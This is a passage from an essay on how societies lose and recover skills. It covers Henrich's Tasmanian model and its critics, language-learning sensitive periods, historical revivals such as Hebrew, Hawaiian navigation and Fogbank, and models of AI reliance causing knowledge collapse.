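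That contrast doesn't prove that the Tasmanians lost anything, because mainlanders may have invented some of their tools after the sea rose. Excavations provide better evidence. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers about 7,000 years old, and one for every fifteen in layers about 4,000 years old. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, and Europeans who described Tasmanian life in detail never mentioned any.

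Wear on ancient bone tools suggests that people used some of them to make warm clothing. By the time Europeans came, Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and greased their bodies against the cold, while people in southern Australia wrapped themselves in possum-skin cloaks. Fish bones are common in Tasmanian sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, when fish may have supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. Fish bones disappear from the sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. Tasmanians kept making stone tools throughout, and the tools became somewhat finer.

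### Henrich's model

In Henrich's model of how a skill such as making fishing nets is passed on, every learner tries to copy the best net maker of the older generation. Most end up worse than she is, because they can't see everything she knows and they misunderstand part of what they see. A few end up better, through luck or experiment, and the best of them becomes the person the next generation copies.

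The average skill of the population then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how widely the copies vary. The natural logarithm, ln N, grows by about 0.69 each time the number of learners doubles. The 0.577 is a constant from the *Gumbel distribution*, the lopsided bell curve Henrich uses for the learners' results.

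In the formula, the best of N people is ahead of the average by β × ln N, a lead that grows with N because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional. Those who copy her fall short of her skill by α − 0.577β on average. The population's average skill rises if her lead is bigger than this shortfall and falls if it is smaller, even though everyone is learning from the best person.

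Suppose α is 7 and β is 1, in arbitrary units of skill. The average copy is then 6.42 below the best person's skill. Among 2,000 learners, the best person is 7.60 above the average, so the average rises by 1.18 per generation. Among 200 learners, the best person is only 5.30 above the average, so the average falls by 1.12. The average stays the same at about 616 learners.

With these numbers, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the person she copies. A population of 2,000 will usually have one or two such learners per generation. A population of 200 will have one about every six generations. In the other generations, even its best new net maker is worse than the one she copied.

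| Learners (N) | Typical copying loss (α) | Change in average skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7 | +1.18 |
| 616 | 7 | 0 |
| 200 | 7 | −1.12 |
| 200 | 5 | +0.88 |
| 2,000 | 8.5 | −0.32 |

An easier skill, with an α of 5, keeps improving among 200 people. A shrinking population could therefore lose its nets while its simpler tools got better, which is how Henrich explains the finer stone tools. The bottom row shows that a population can also lose a skill without shrinking, if its members get worse at copying.

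Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners. He started from about 4,000 inhabitants when Europeans arrived, halved that number because men and women did different work, and then left out children and older people. Before the sea rose, Tasmanians had about twice as much land and were in touch with people on the mainland, so they had many more people to learn from. But Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real skill, so the model shows how Tasmanians could have lost their nets, not that 800 learners were too few to keep them.

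In the model, the decline stops once people have fallen back on techniques simple enough for a population of their size to maintain. This could also explain why nobody brought the old techniques back for good. A gifted person might reinvent the net, but the skill would fade again if too few people copied her.

### Whom people really copy

Henrich's model assumes that everyone learns from the most skilled person. He knows this is unrealistic, since nobody could find the best net maker among 800 people scattered across an island and have her train everyone. But he argues that if skills decline even when everyone learns from the best, they should decline faster when people learn from someone worse.

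Vaesen (2012) tested Henrich's result under other assumptions in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*. He first replaced the Gumbel distribution with a bell curve. Henrich's result still held, although populations that stayed above about 500 then lost little by shrinking. He next changed whom people copy, using a related model by Powell and colleagues. Population size hardly mattered when learners copied an adult at random, and it didn't matter at all when they copied whatever most people did.

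In 2012 Vaesen accepted Henrich's defense, but *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) used the same simulations as evidence against Henrich. Both positions have some merit. If people mostly copy what is common, a population of any size can keep only fairly simple skills. Complex skills are then easy to lose, as Henrich says, but a fall in population can't explain the loss, because the larger population couldn't have kept them either.

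Vaesen and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents. Henrich had already calculated that if people copy the best person only some of the time and their parents otherwise, average skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. But his formula gives no change when everyone copies a parent, which is right only if children match their parents on average. If they fall short of their parents as well, the population needs more learners than he calculated.

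Another objection is that people can respond to a loss. Vaesen and colleagues imagine a group that used to net 100 fish a day and now nets 90. It might practice more, trade for food, or accept 90 fish, and it has no obvious reason to switch to fishing with a line. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity*, point out that Henrich's formula covers only how well people make nets. His argument also depends on people giving up nets, a step he describes only in words. Cruder nets might also be easier to copy, so the decline could stop at a simple net.

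The critics also question what counts as a complex skill, which Henrich takes to be one that is hard to copy. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) examined how such models define complexity. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the paper found that if complexity means how much a thing's parts depend on one another, population size matters only under some conditions.

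### What the Tasmanians gave up

According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only tools that archaeologists know the Tasmanians stopped making. A person makes one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Long after they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians were still making baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were probably harder to learn and so, on Henrich's account, should have been lost first.

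The two sides also disagree about some of the facts. Henrich writes that the quality of bone tools declined gradually before they vanished, as his model predicts, while Andersson and Read find no evidence of a gradual decline. Vaesen and colleagues call the bark canoes seaworthy, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled through cold water.

Andersson and Read think the Tasmanians may have stopped needing some of these things. They write that, with one exception, bone points come only from very cold periods, when people needed clothing. Fishing may not have been worth the effort. One early study found that the Tasmanian diet had too much protein and too few carbohydrates. The fish they could catch were lean and would have added more protein, whereas shellfish contain some carbohydrate.

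Henrich had already replied in 2004 to earlier arguments of this kind. He compared the Tasmanians to the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who also lived on seals, shellfish and birds in a cold, windy place. The Ona and Yahgan fished, and they had bows, barbed spears, nets, bone tools, sewn capes and moccasins. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. If a cold coast made such equipment useless, the Ona and Yahgan should have dropped it too. Henrich also asked why the Tasmanians wouldn't have kept some skill at fishing to use in years when other food was scarce.

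| Technique | Why some think Tasmanians lost it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Bone points | Present for thousands of years, then absent | They were easy to make, so the model doesn't explain their loss |
| Warm clothing | Wear on bone tools suggests people once made it | The climate became milder |
| Fishing | Fish bones stop about 3,800 years ago | The bones may come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered |
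| Nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers | Mainlanders had them | Tasmanians may never have had them |

Henrich answers the point about seals by noting that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. He adds that if the Tasmanians never fished, that would be just as puzzling, because their neighbors fished successfully. This is a fair reply if the question is why their toolkit was so small, but a technique they never had is no evidence that populations lose skills. The firm evidence of loss is one fairly simple tool, and the evidence that they lost fishing is good but disputed.

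### Other populations and laboratory groups

If Henrich is right, larger populations should generally have more complex tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found this pattern in 40 farming and herding groups. But Collard later joined Vaesen in criticizing the theory, and in their 2016 paper they counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause. Two supported Henrich and six didn't. In four of those six, environmental risk, such as the danger of going hungry if a hunt fails, was the only factor associated with complex tools.

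The Inuit are the hardest case for the theory. Andersson and Read describe a community of about 400 people in eastern Greenland who made a harpoon with 36 parts. They report that Henrich now agrees that the Inuit developed such tools in response to their environment, and that his model doesn't explain them. A small population can evidently keep up a very difficult skill when people's lives depend on it. This is somewhat reassuring about small populations, but it gives less reassurance about skills that people no longer need.

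Laboratory experiments have tested the idea more directly, by having people copy a task from those who did it before them. Andersson and Read review several:

- Caldwell and Millen had people build paper airplanes in groups of one to three, and larger groups did no better.
- Muthukrishna and colleagues, including Henrich, objected that anyone can copy a paper airplane. In their own experiment, groups of five did better after several rounds than people working one at a time.
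- Kempe and Mesoudi got a similar result with groups of three.
- Derex and colleagues used groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. In each round, participants drew either an arrowhead, which was easy and earned a small but safe reward, or a fishing net, which was harder and could earn more. Larger groups were more likely to keep the net going.

Andersson and Read aren't persuaded by the last result. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of remembering how to draw the net. At least one person will remember it in 51% of groups of two and in almost all groups of sixteen, even if nobody learns from anyone else. They also note that groups of sixteen performed worse than groups of eight. Derex and colleagues replied that they expect group size to matter mainly through such sampling effects. That is reasonable, but in Henrich's mechanism a large group helps because it produces a learner who surpasses her teacher.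 None of these groups had more than sixteen members, so the experiments can't show whether real populations have a threshold in the hundreds.

### Were the Tasmanians a people in decline?

Europeans once took the simple tools of the Tasmanians as a sign that the Tasmanians were primitive or degenerate. As late as 1977, the archaeologist Rhys Jones, whose excavations Henrich relies on, wrote of a "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects this view. In his model, he assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, and he considers particular skills that are hard to copy, some of which may decline while others improve.

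Vaesen and colleagues also point to the Tasmanians' creation stories and to a rich repertoire of song and dance recorded into the 1830s. Many of these would have been harder to learn than making a bone point, but they leave nothing for archaeologists to find. Andersson and Read cite Taylor's suggestion that some peoples deliberately rely on knowledge and physical skill, and avoid equipment they would have to carry and repair. Tasmanian women, for example, dived for shellfish in cold water. Henrich knows of no other people in a cold climate who did this.

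Some writers have also claimed that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire. Henrich mentions this only in a note, where he calls it uncertain "at best", and he doesn't base his argument on it. He reports that a detailed investigation by Gott put the claim in serious doubt, and that at least some groups could probably make fire when Europeans arrived.

Whatever happened to the bone points, the Tasmanian case is a poor example of a society collapsing because it forgot skills. The Tasmanians lived on their island for more than thirty thousand years, about ten thousand of them in isolation. British colonization devastated them in the nineteenth century, and their lack of fishhooks did not contribute. Their descendants live in Tasmania today.

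### How far the comparison with AI goes

Henrich's N is the number of people who learn a skill themselves. If AI does the work and fewer people learn the skill, N falls even if the population is growing. This hardly matters for common skills. In the earlier example, with an α of 7, the skill would still improve by 5.8 per generation in a country where 200,000 people learned it. If the effect is real, it would threaten difficult skills that only a few hundred people practice, such as an unusual kind of surgery. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* uses a model to suggest that dividing into specialized guilds may increase a society's total knowledge but also make it more likely to lose some of it. A drop in junior hiring could therefore matter more for a small specialty than for a large profession.

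AI may also make copying worse, which Henrich's model treats as a rise in α, as surgical robots did for the residents who mostly watched. A drop in β would also do harm, because a population improves through the few learners who do something different and better. If people who learned from the same AI all worked similarly, and β fell from 1 to 0.8, a population of 2,000 would go from gaining 1.18 per generation to losing 0.46. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* supports part of this worry, since it finds that a population in which many people learn from one source can behave like a much smaller one.

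But AI could just as well reduce α. If good tutoring cut it from 7 to 5, even 200 learners would improve.

A more basic difference is that the Tasmanians had no records. In Henrich's model, skill keeps falling because the best net maker dies and the next generation has to copy someone worse. An AI that keeps the skill at its highest level and can teach it doesn't die. Learners would still fall short of it, by 6.42 on average in the example, but their children would learn from the same teacher and fall short by the same amount, so the loss wouldn't build up over generations. Books and videos already preserve skills to some extent, though they capture tacit knowledge less well.

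The Tasmanians were also isolated, unlike people today. A population that loses a skill can usually relearn it from another that kept it, and the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* suggests that populations in contact can also combine what they know into new inventions. This is a good reason to expect fewer losses than in Tasmania, unless people everywhere hand the same work to AI at about the same time, in which case there might be few populations left to relearn the skill from.

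The critics' explanation resembles the situation with AI more closely than Henrich's does. If Andersson and Read are right, the Tasmanians stopped making bone points because they no longer needed them, much as people may stop writing letters when a machine writes better ones. To explain the Tasmanians' disgust at fish, Henrich suggests that once fish had dropped out of the diet, later generations never encountered the idea of eating it, so when Europeans offered them fish, it seemed merely slimy and smelly. A generation can have a sensible reason for giving something up, and its grandchildren can then fail to see why anyone would want it, just as the granddaughter who has never read a lease may not see why anyone would want to read one.

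### When people stop making the effort

Everyone in Henrich's model tries to learn. In Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, the number of people stays the same and knowledge disappears because they try less. (The beginners in Ide's model of workplaces keep trying too, but automation moves some of them to worse teachers.)

Acemoglu and colleagues, economists and engineers at MIT, distinguish two kinds of knowledge. A doctor needs *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as what is wrong with the patient in front of her. When she works through a difficult case for a patient's sake, she learns about that patient and also adds a little to what doctors in general know, though she gains nothing herself from that addition. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and treatments appear, so doctors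 have to keep renewing it.

Suppose an AI now tells the doctor what is wrong with the patient. She makes a better decision but has less reason to work through the case herself, so she adds less to the general knowledge that the next doctors inherit. In the model, people with little general knowledge also gain less from effort, because they can't make use of what they find out about a patient. So the next doctors make less effort too.

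How far this goes depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls, which economists call the *elasticity* of effort. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the threshold is 4, where a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. Below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge without starting a self-reinforcing decline. Above 4, a society that falls below a certain level of knowledge slides toward having none. Once AI passes a certain accuracy, this happens to every society with an elasticity above 4, no matter how much it knew to begin with. They call this slide *knowledge collapse*.

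Under either condition, more accurate AI helps people up to a point at best. Beyond that point, the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. In the model, people can't use advice about their own case without general knowledge, so their long-run welfare falls toward zero as the AI approaches perfect accuracy.

Having more people share what they learn helps, but not by much. The accuracy of AI that a society can withstand grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge. In Henrich's formula, the copying loss that a population can withstand also grows with the logarithm of its size. In either model, a pool of a million people can therefore withstand only about twice as much as a pool of a thousand. The resemblance is partly a coincidence, because the logarithm comes from how slowly the skill of a group's best member rises with the group's size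 in Henrich's model, and from how quickly people lose interest in working things out as AI gets better in the other.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, take the model seriously but stress that it predicts collapse only under certain conditions. Nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to its reward, and professional standards or curiosity may keep people working. The fraction experiment suggests that effort can fall a lot, but it didn't measure this response either. People may also spend the effort they save on harder problems, which could add to general knowledge.

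The best direct evidence concerns Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites and to places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, nobody else can read the answer later. Kallel and El Louadi point out that some of the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company websites, where researchers can't see it, but beginners can't see it there either.

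The model's least realistic assumption for advanced AI is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension where AI produces some general knowledge without human help. After a collapse, people are then left with whatever general knowledge the AI can supply. An AI that outperforms people at most tasks could supply a great deal and use it on their behalf. Decisions might then stay excellent even though the people who benefit from them understand very little. The model measures welfare by how well decisions turn out and how much effort they take, so this outcome would not count as a harm. Russell fears something close to it, but an economist would need some other reason to object.

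Acemoglu and colleagues propose deliberately making AI's advice less accurate. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents while people rebuild their shared knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible and would rather improve the ways people share and check what they know. A cap would also stop an AI that reliably did what its user wanted from giving its best answer. That would be hard to defend to a patient who gets a worse diagnosis today so that doctors might know more in thirty years.

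Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects to a different part of the model, which is how it treats generations. Each one consists of identical people who make one choice about effort, and no two overlap. Robbins argues that adding older people who are still alive would change the main results about when knowledge is stable. In the family with the landlord, the grandmother can still read a lease, and she might teach the girl even though neither needs the skill. Henrich's model and this one both leave out that kind of teaching, though it could continue only as long as someone in the family had the skill.

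## Whether a missed skill can be recovered later

If a girl's grandmother dies before teaching her to read a lease, the girl could still try to learn at thirty, from a book or from the AI. Russell expects that once a civilization stops teaching its members, the loss will be very hard to reverse. If he is wrong, what children skip matters much less, because they can learn it as adults if they want it.

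Some skills have a *sensitive period*, an age range in which people learn them far more easily than they can later. Other skills are harder to learn later only because adults have less free time than children. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in language, where they have found both kinds of skill.

### A first language

Most babies who are born deaf see no sign language until well after infancy. They can't hear the speech around them, and lipreading helps little because people make most speech sounds inside the mouth. Some are nine or older before they live among people whose language they can follow.

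*Rethinking the critical period* (Mayberry and Kluender, 2017) describes a comparison of two groups of deaf adults who had started learning American Sign Language at the same ages, between about 8 and 12, and had used it for at least 20 years. The first group had grown up hearing and speaking English until they became deaf. The second group were born deaf and had picked up very little language of any kind before learning to sign. When asked to repeat signed sentences, the first group did nearly as well as people who had signed from birth, but the second group did badly.

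Both groups had started equally late and practiced equally long, so a late start can't be the whole explanation. The harm seems to come from reaching that age without any language. *Linguistic ability and early language exposure* (Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, 2002) found that people who had a language in infancy learned a new one well later, whether they were deaf or hearing and whether the early language was signed or spoken. Deaf people with little early language did poorly.

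The difficulty can extend to very simple sentences. Miles, Hatrak and colleagues (2024), in *Argument ordering in simple sentences*, asked 11 deaf adults who had started signing between the ages of 9 and 21 to describe drawings, such as a man kissing a woman. In American Sign Language, as in English, word order usually shows who did what to whom. One of the 11 described a girl eating a cookie as "cookie eat girl" and a boy reading a book as "boy read book". The researchers repeatedly showed both the late starters and people who had signed from birth model sentences to copy. Those who had signed from birth followed the model in about 80% of their descriptions. The late starters followed it in 32%, although they had all been signing for years.

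Nine of these 11 people grew up in countries where they got little or no special schooling, so they had missed more than language. An earlier study by Elissa Newport found that age affected more complicated grammar but not basic word order. Researchers therefore disagree about how deep the damage goes, but they have repeatedly found it in people with decades of practice. The damage also seems selective, since Miles and colleagues report that late starters can judge quantities as well as anyone.

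This is the best evidence that a person can miss a skill for good, but aligned AI is unlikely to cause this loss, because a child who talks to an assistant all day gets plenty of language. AI that signs might even help deaf children. Gale and Martin (2026) write in *Deaf children's early sign language access* that deaf children still arrive at kindergarten with language delays, which are preventable and come from obstacles around the child.

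The studies are more worrying as a hint that some later learning depends on an early foundation. A person who has one language can add another at twelve or at forty, but someone who learned none in early childhood struggles with every later one. If reasoning or sustained attention also needed an early foundation, a child who handed all her thinking to AI might be unable to make up for it later. Nobody has shown that they do, and it would be hard to find out because almost every child so far has had to think for herself.

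### A second language

People who start a second language as adults usually end up with an accent and some grammatical mistakes, while those who start as small children often don't. Later starters could do worse even if the ability to learn languages stayed the same throughout childhood, as Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker explain in *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018). If people learned grammar equally well until they were 15 and much worse after that, and mastering a language took ten years, someone who started at six would have only nine good years and would end up slightly short. Final results would get worse for everyone who started after five, even though nobody's ability had changed before 15.

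The researchers needed a huge sample to separate the ability to learn grammar from years of practice. They put a grammar quiz online, designed to guess each person's native language and dialect, and it spread widely on social media. From 669,498 people's answers, they estimated that the ability stays steady until about age 17.4 and then declines. Chen and Hartshorne (2021), in *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects*, added more people, improved the statistics and estimated that the decline begins at about 18.

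Van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Period Claim Revisited*, interpreted the same answers differently after fitting separate curves for different kinds of learners. A gradual decline fitted better for people who had spoken English from birth or had moved early to an English-speaking country. Only people who learned English abroad, or who moved later, showed a sudden drop, at about 19. The researchers suggest that schooling may explain the drop, because many people stop having lessons at that age and their progress slows whatever is happening in their brains.

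If van der Slik and colleagues are right, starting late would be much less of a disadvantage for an adult who could arrange her life like a schoolchild's. Some evidence supports this. Adults at first learn a new language faster than children, and fall behind only over the years. Mayberry and Kluender mention two women, both married to Egyptian men, who were first exposed to Egyptian Arabic in their early twenties. Eight of 13 teachers of Arabic thought from their speech that they were native speakers.

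They were exceptional learners, but adults in general may learn languages better than people think. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* (2020) reports that between 33% and 91% of adult learners of English scored within the range of native speakers, depending on the measure. Those who learned in classrooms had had about 2,220 hours of lessons on average, whereas a native speaker who hears English for eight hours a day has heard 87,600 hours of it by the age of thirty.

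Still, 2,220 hours is a lot for an adult to find. At four hours a week, it takes almost eleven years.

### Learning to read as an adult

Reading is closer to the skills that children might hand to AI. Many adults in rich countries went to school but still can't read well enough for everyday life. In Germany, one group of these adults took an intensive seven-month program. *Changed functional connectivity at rest in functional illiterates after extensive literacy training* (2020) reports that their tests included a first-grade spelling test, with 32 words to write from dictation. *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults* (2013) reports that intensive training clearly improved adults' reading and writing and changed how their brains responded to written words. But several other recent courses for adults had only low to moderate effects, and children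 taught by similar methods had gained considerably more.

*A Review about Functional Illiteracy* (2016) notes that researchers are very skeptical of adult literacy programs. But *Adults' reading engagement and wellbeing in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2023) cites a randomized trial in Canada in which teaching basic skills to hotel and restaurant staff substantially improved their reading, their work and their employers' profits. The staff could use what they learned at work right away.

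The granddaughter might do better than the adults in these courses. Most of them had tried to learn to read as children and failed, so they include many people who find it unusually hard. She has never tried to reason her way through a contract and may be good at it. But she may also have less reason to learn. An adult who can't read a bus timetable has a reason to sign up for a course every time she misses the bus, and even that is often not enough. She would not have that reason if an AI read everything aloud to her. Iqbal, Iqbal and colleagues (2018), in *Fighting adult illiteracy with the help of the environmental print material*, blame the weak results of adult programs on a lack of motivation, which they put down to dull material. They tried teaching people in Pakistan from the printed words they already saw around them.

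There is no good evidence of a sensitive period for learning fractions, essay writing or how to read a lease, so someone who missed these skills as a child could probably still learn all three at thirty. But each skill depends on others. An adult who also reads slowly and has never had to follow a long argument will have to work on both before she can understand a lease. She has only her free evenings for this, while a child has about twelve years set aside for learning and adults who insist that she use them.

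### Skills that came back from living teachers

The loss can look different for a society, because a few people who still have a skill can teach it to the rest. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, consider the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland the best documented case of a small population losing useful technology. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people, who knew the most, and the survivors followed custom and buried the dead with their belongings. Explorers who spent winters there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no *leisters*, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few fish even though the streams were full of them.

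The Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks and other tools had existed, but nobody could make them. In about 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived, and the Polar Inuit took up the tools at once. Their population, which had been falling, began to grow. For decades afterwards, their kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, not slim like those of West Greenland.

This case avoids one weakness of the Tasmanian one, because people took the tools back quickly, which suggests they had needed them all along. Its dates are less certain. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) re-examines an old kayak found in the region in 1921 and offers new dates for it. If the Polar Inuit had given up kayaks well before the 1820s, the epidemic wouldn't explain the loss, and they would have gone without them for more than forty years.

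Hawaiians had to look further for a teacher. Their ancestors reached the islands by canoe, steering by the stars, the swells and the flight of birds, but by the twentieth century nobody in Hawaii could navigate long distances that way. In the 1970s enthusiasts built a large double-hulled canoe, *Hōkūleʻa*, to show that it could be done. They found their navigator, Mau Piailug, on Satawal, a tiny island thousands of kilometers away in Micronesia, where his grandfather had taught him as a child. In 1976 he guided the canoe from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. A young Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, studied the stars in a planetarium and then learned from Piailug, and in 1980 he navigated the same route himself. Some navigators across the Pacific now trace their training to Piailug.

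Piailug was one of the few such navigators left, and he agreed to teach outsiders partly because young men on his own island were losing interest. If the Hawaiians had started thirty years later, they might have found no one to teach them. They learned and adapted a related Micronesian method, not exactly the one their ancestors had used. Similarly, the Polar Inuit spent decades using kayaks of another people's design.

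By the 1970s most fluent speakers of Māori in New Zealand were middle-aged or older, and few children were learning it at home, even though they lived with people who could teach it. In 1982 Māori communities began to open *kōhanga reo*, or "language nests", preschools where older speakers looked after small children entirely in Māori. Many of the parents couldn't speak the language, so the grandparents' generation taught it to the grandchildren directly. In the 2023 census, more than 200,000 people, only about 4% of the country, said they could hold a conversation in Māori. Outside the home and the classroom, English is still easier almost everywhere.

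The language nests began with children at the age when they learn languages best, which a course for adults couldn't have done.

### Skills that came back from records

Spoken Hebrew is the most famous case of a skill that people recovered when no one alive had it in full. Jews had stopped speaking Hebrew in daily life by about the third century, though they still prayed, read and wrote in it. In the 1880s Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who had settled in Jerusalem, raised his son to speak only Hebrew. Schoolteachers in the new Jewish settlements then taught every subject in it. They had learned it from books and often spoke it stiffly, but their pupils used it with one another, and within about forty years it was the everyday language of much of the Jewish population of Palestine.

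This shows that texts can be enough to revive a language, but many people in every generation had learned to read these texts, and some Jews from different countries had used Hebrew to talk to each other. The revivers also all spoke other languages fluently and borrowed freely from them. They were adding a second language to a first, which is the easier of the two tasks that the deaf studies distinguish.

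In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. The physics would survive in textbooks, but the know-how would die with the designers, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat something like the original invention.

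The main evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* comes from countries that tried to copy the first bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but building a bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The British also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the original. Part of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so missing know-how doesn't explain all of it.

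An American experiment suggests the opposite. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Nth Country Experiment*, three of them, working part-time, produced a workable design in about three years. They never had to build the bomb, and much of the tacit knowledge lies in building it, though MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly. The physicists also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had spent about twenty years in school and university, without which a good library would have been of little use to them.

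Weapons makers have since lost a smaller skill and had to relearn it. In 2000 the American nuclear weapons agency began refurbishing an old warhead containing a material code-named Fogbank. The GAO, the audit office of the American Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Nearly everyone who knew how had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. The agency allowed two years to relearn the process. It spent $69 million on problems with the material, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late.

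Bad planning caused much of this, since the new factory opened about a year late after disputes over safety rules. But the agency had already learned from an earlier warhead that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The agency did eventually succeed, and in a statement published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it describes the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

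| Skill | What survived | Who taught it again | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar Inuit kayaks | A memory that kayaks existed | Migrants from Baffin Island | About 40 years |
| Long-distance navigation in Hawaii | Stories, and a related skill in Micronesia | Mau Piailug | Several centuries |
| Māori as a children's language | Older speakers | The grandparents' generation | About one generation |
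| Hebrew as a spoken language | Texts, and many people who read them | Parents and teachers who had learned it from books | About 1,700 years |
| Making Fogbank | A few records and a pilot plant | Nobody; engineers worked it out again | One or two decades |

The length of the gap is a poor guide to how hard the recovery was. Hebrew came back after seventeen centuries because people had kept up most of the skill, while the Polar Inuit went forty years without recovering their lost skills until someone who had them arrived. These cases are all successes. Many more languages have died than have come back, and skills that vanished without a record don't appear in any table.

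Russell's claim that the loss would be very hard to reverse is therefore too strong for a skill that someone still has. It fits better when the last people with the skill have died and left only a description. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that people who want a loss to be permanent would have to dismantle a whole network of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, and that the erosion of tacit knowledge is only one part of that. A society that merely stops practicing a skill usually leaves more to rebuild from than such dismantling would.

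### Rebuilding a shrine every twenty years

People can avoid the problem by practicing a skill regularly, whether or not anyone needs the result. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main Shinto shrines every twenty years on neighboring plots, and craftspeople remake the robes, swords and other treasures inside. The custom dates from the seventh century, and the last rebuilding was in 2013, with the next due in 2033. A carpenter who helps as an apprentice in his twenties can be in charge in his forties and advise in his sixties, so apprentices learn from people who have done the work.

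The old buildings don't urgently need replacing, and a modern firm could make sturdier ones. But the shrine's keepers treat the rebuilding as a religious duty, which gives each generation a reason to pay for it whether or not it needs carpenters. The rebuilding of the main shrines still stopped for more than 120 years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. When it resumed, carpenters who had kept building other shrines presumably helped.

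A school could copy the idea on a small scale by having every class write letters, settle a dispute or plan a journey without AI once a term. That would take much less effort than recovering the skill later, but a head teacher who thought it was a waste of time could end it.

### An archive that can teach

The strongest reply to this worry is that AI removes the cause of these losses. The Polar Inuit lost the ability to build kayaks because the people who knew how died, and the weapons agency lost the ability to make Fogbank because its engineers retired. AI doesn't die or retire, and unlike a book, it can demonstrate a skill, watch someone try it, and point out what went wrong.

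Boyd and colleagues describe two expeditions to King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships there in 1846. His expedition had an extensive library and three years' food, and the island is rich in animals, but every man died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in 1903 and 1904. The local Netsilik Inuit taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his whole crew survived. *The cultural evolution of technology* estimates that a manual of Inuit technology would run to hundreds of pages. Franklin's men had no such manual, and starving sailors might not have got far with one. An AI that had the Netsilik's knowledge, and could see that the seam on a half-sewn boot would leak, would have been much more like Amundsen's teachers than like Franklin's library.

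AI would also remove the shortage of teachers that slowed every recovery in the table. Piailug could teach only a few people at a time, and the language nests depended on how many older speakers could come in each morning. A million people could start relearning a skill from AI on the same day, so a whole population might need little more time than one person. The trials in which students learned physics and fractions from AI tutors suggest that this is realistic for school subjects.

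So a skill that capable AI has is unlikely to be lost for good, and Russell's trillion years of learning would still be available to anyone who asked. The remaining difficulties concern the people who would have to learn the skill.

People would need a reason to relearn a missed skill. The Polar Inuit relearned theirs because of hunger. The other revivals are more encouraging, because nobody in Hawaii needed a canoe to get to Tahiti in 1976, and Māori parents could already talk to their children in English. People relearned these skills because they felt the skills were theirs and that others had taken them away or they themselves had let them lapse. That motive is powerful even without a practical need, which counts against Russell's view that effort fades once the need does. But people feel it more readily about languages and canoes than about fractions, and it depends on their remembering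 the loss.

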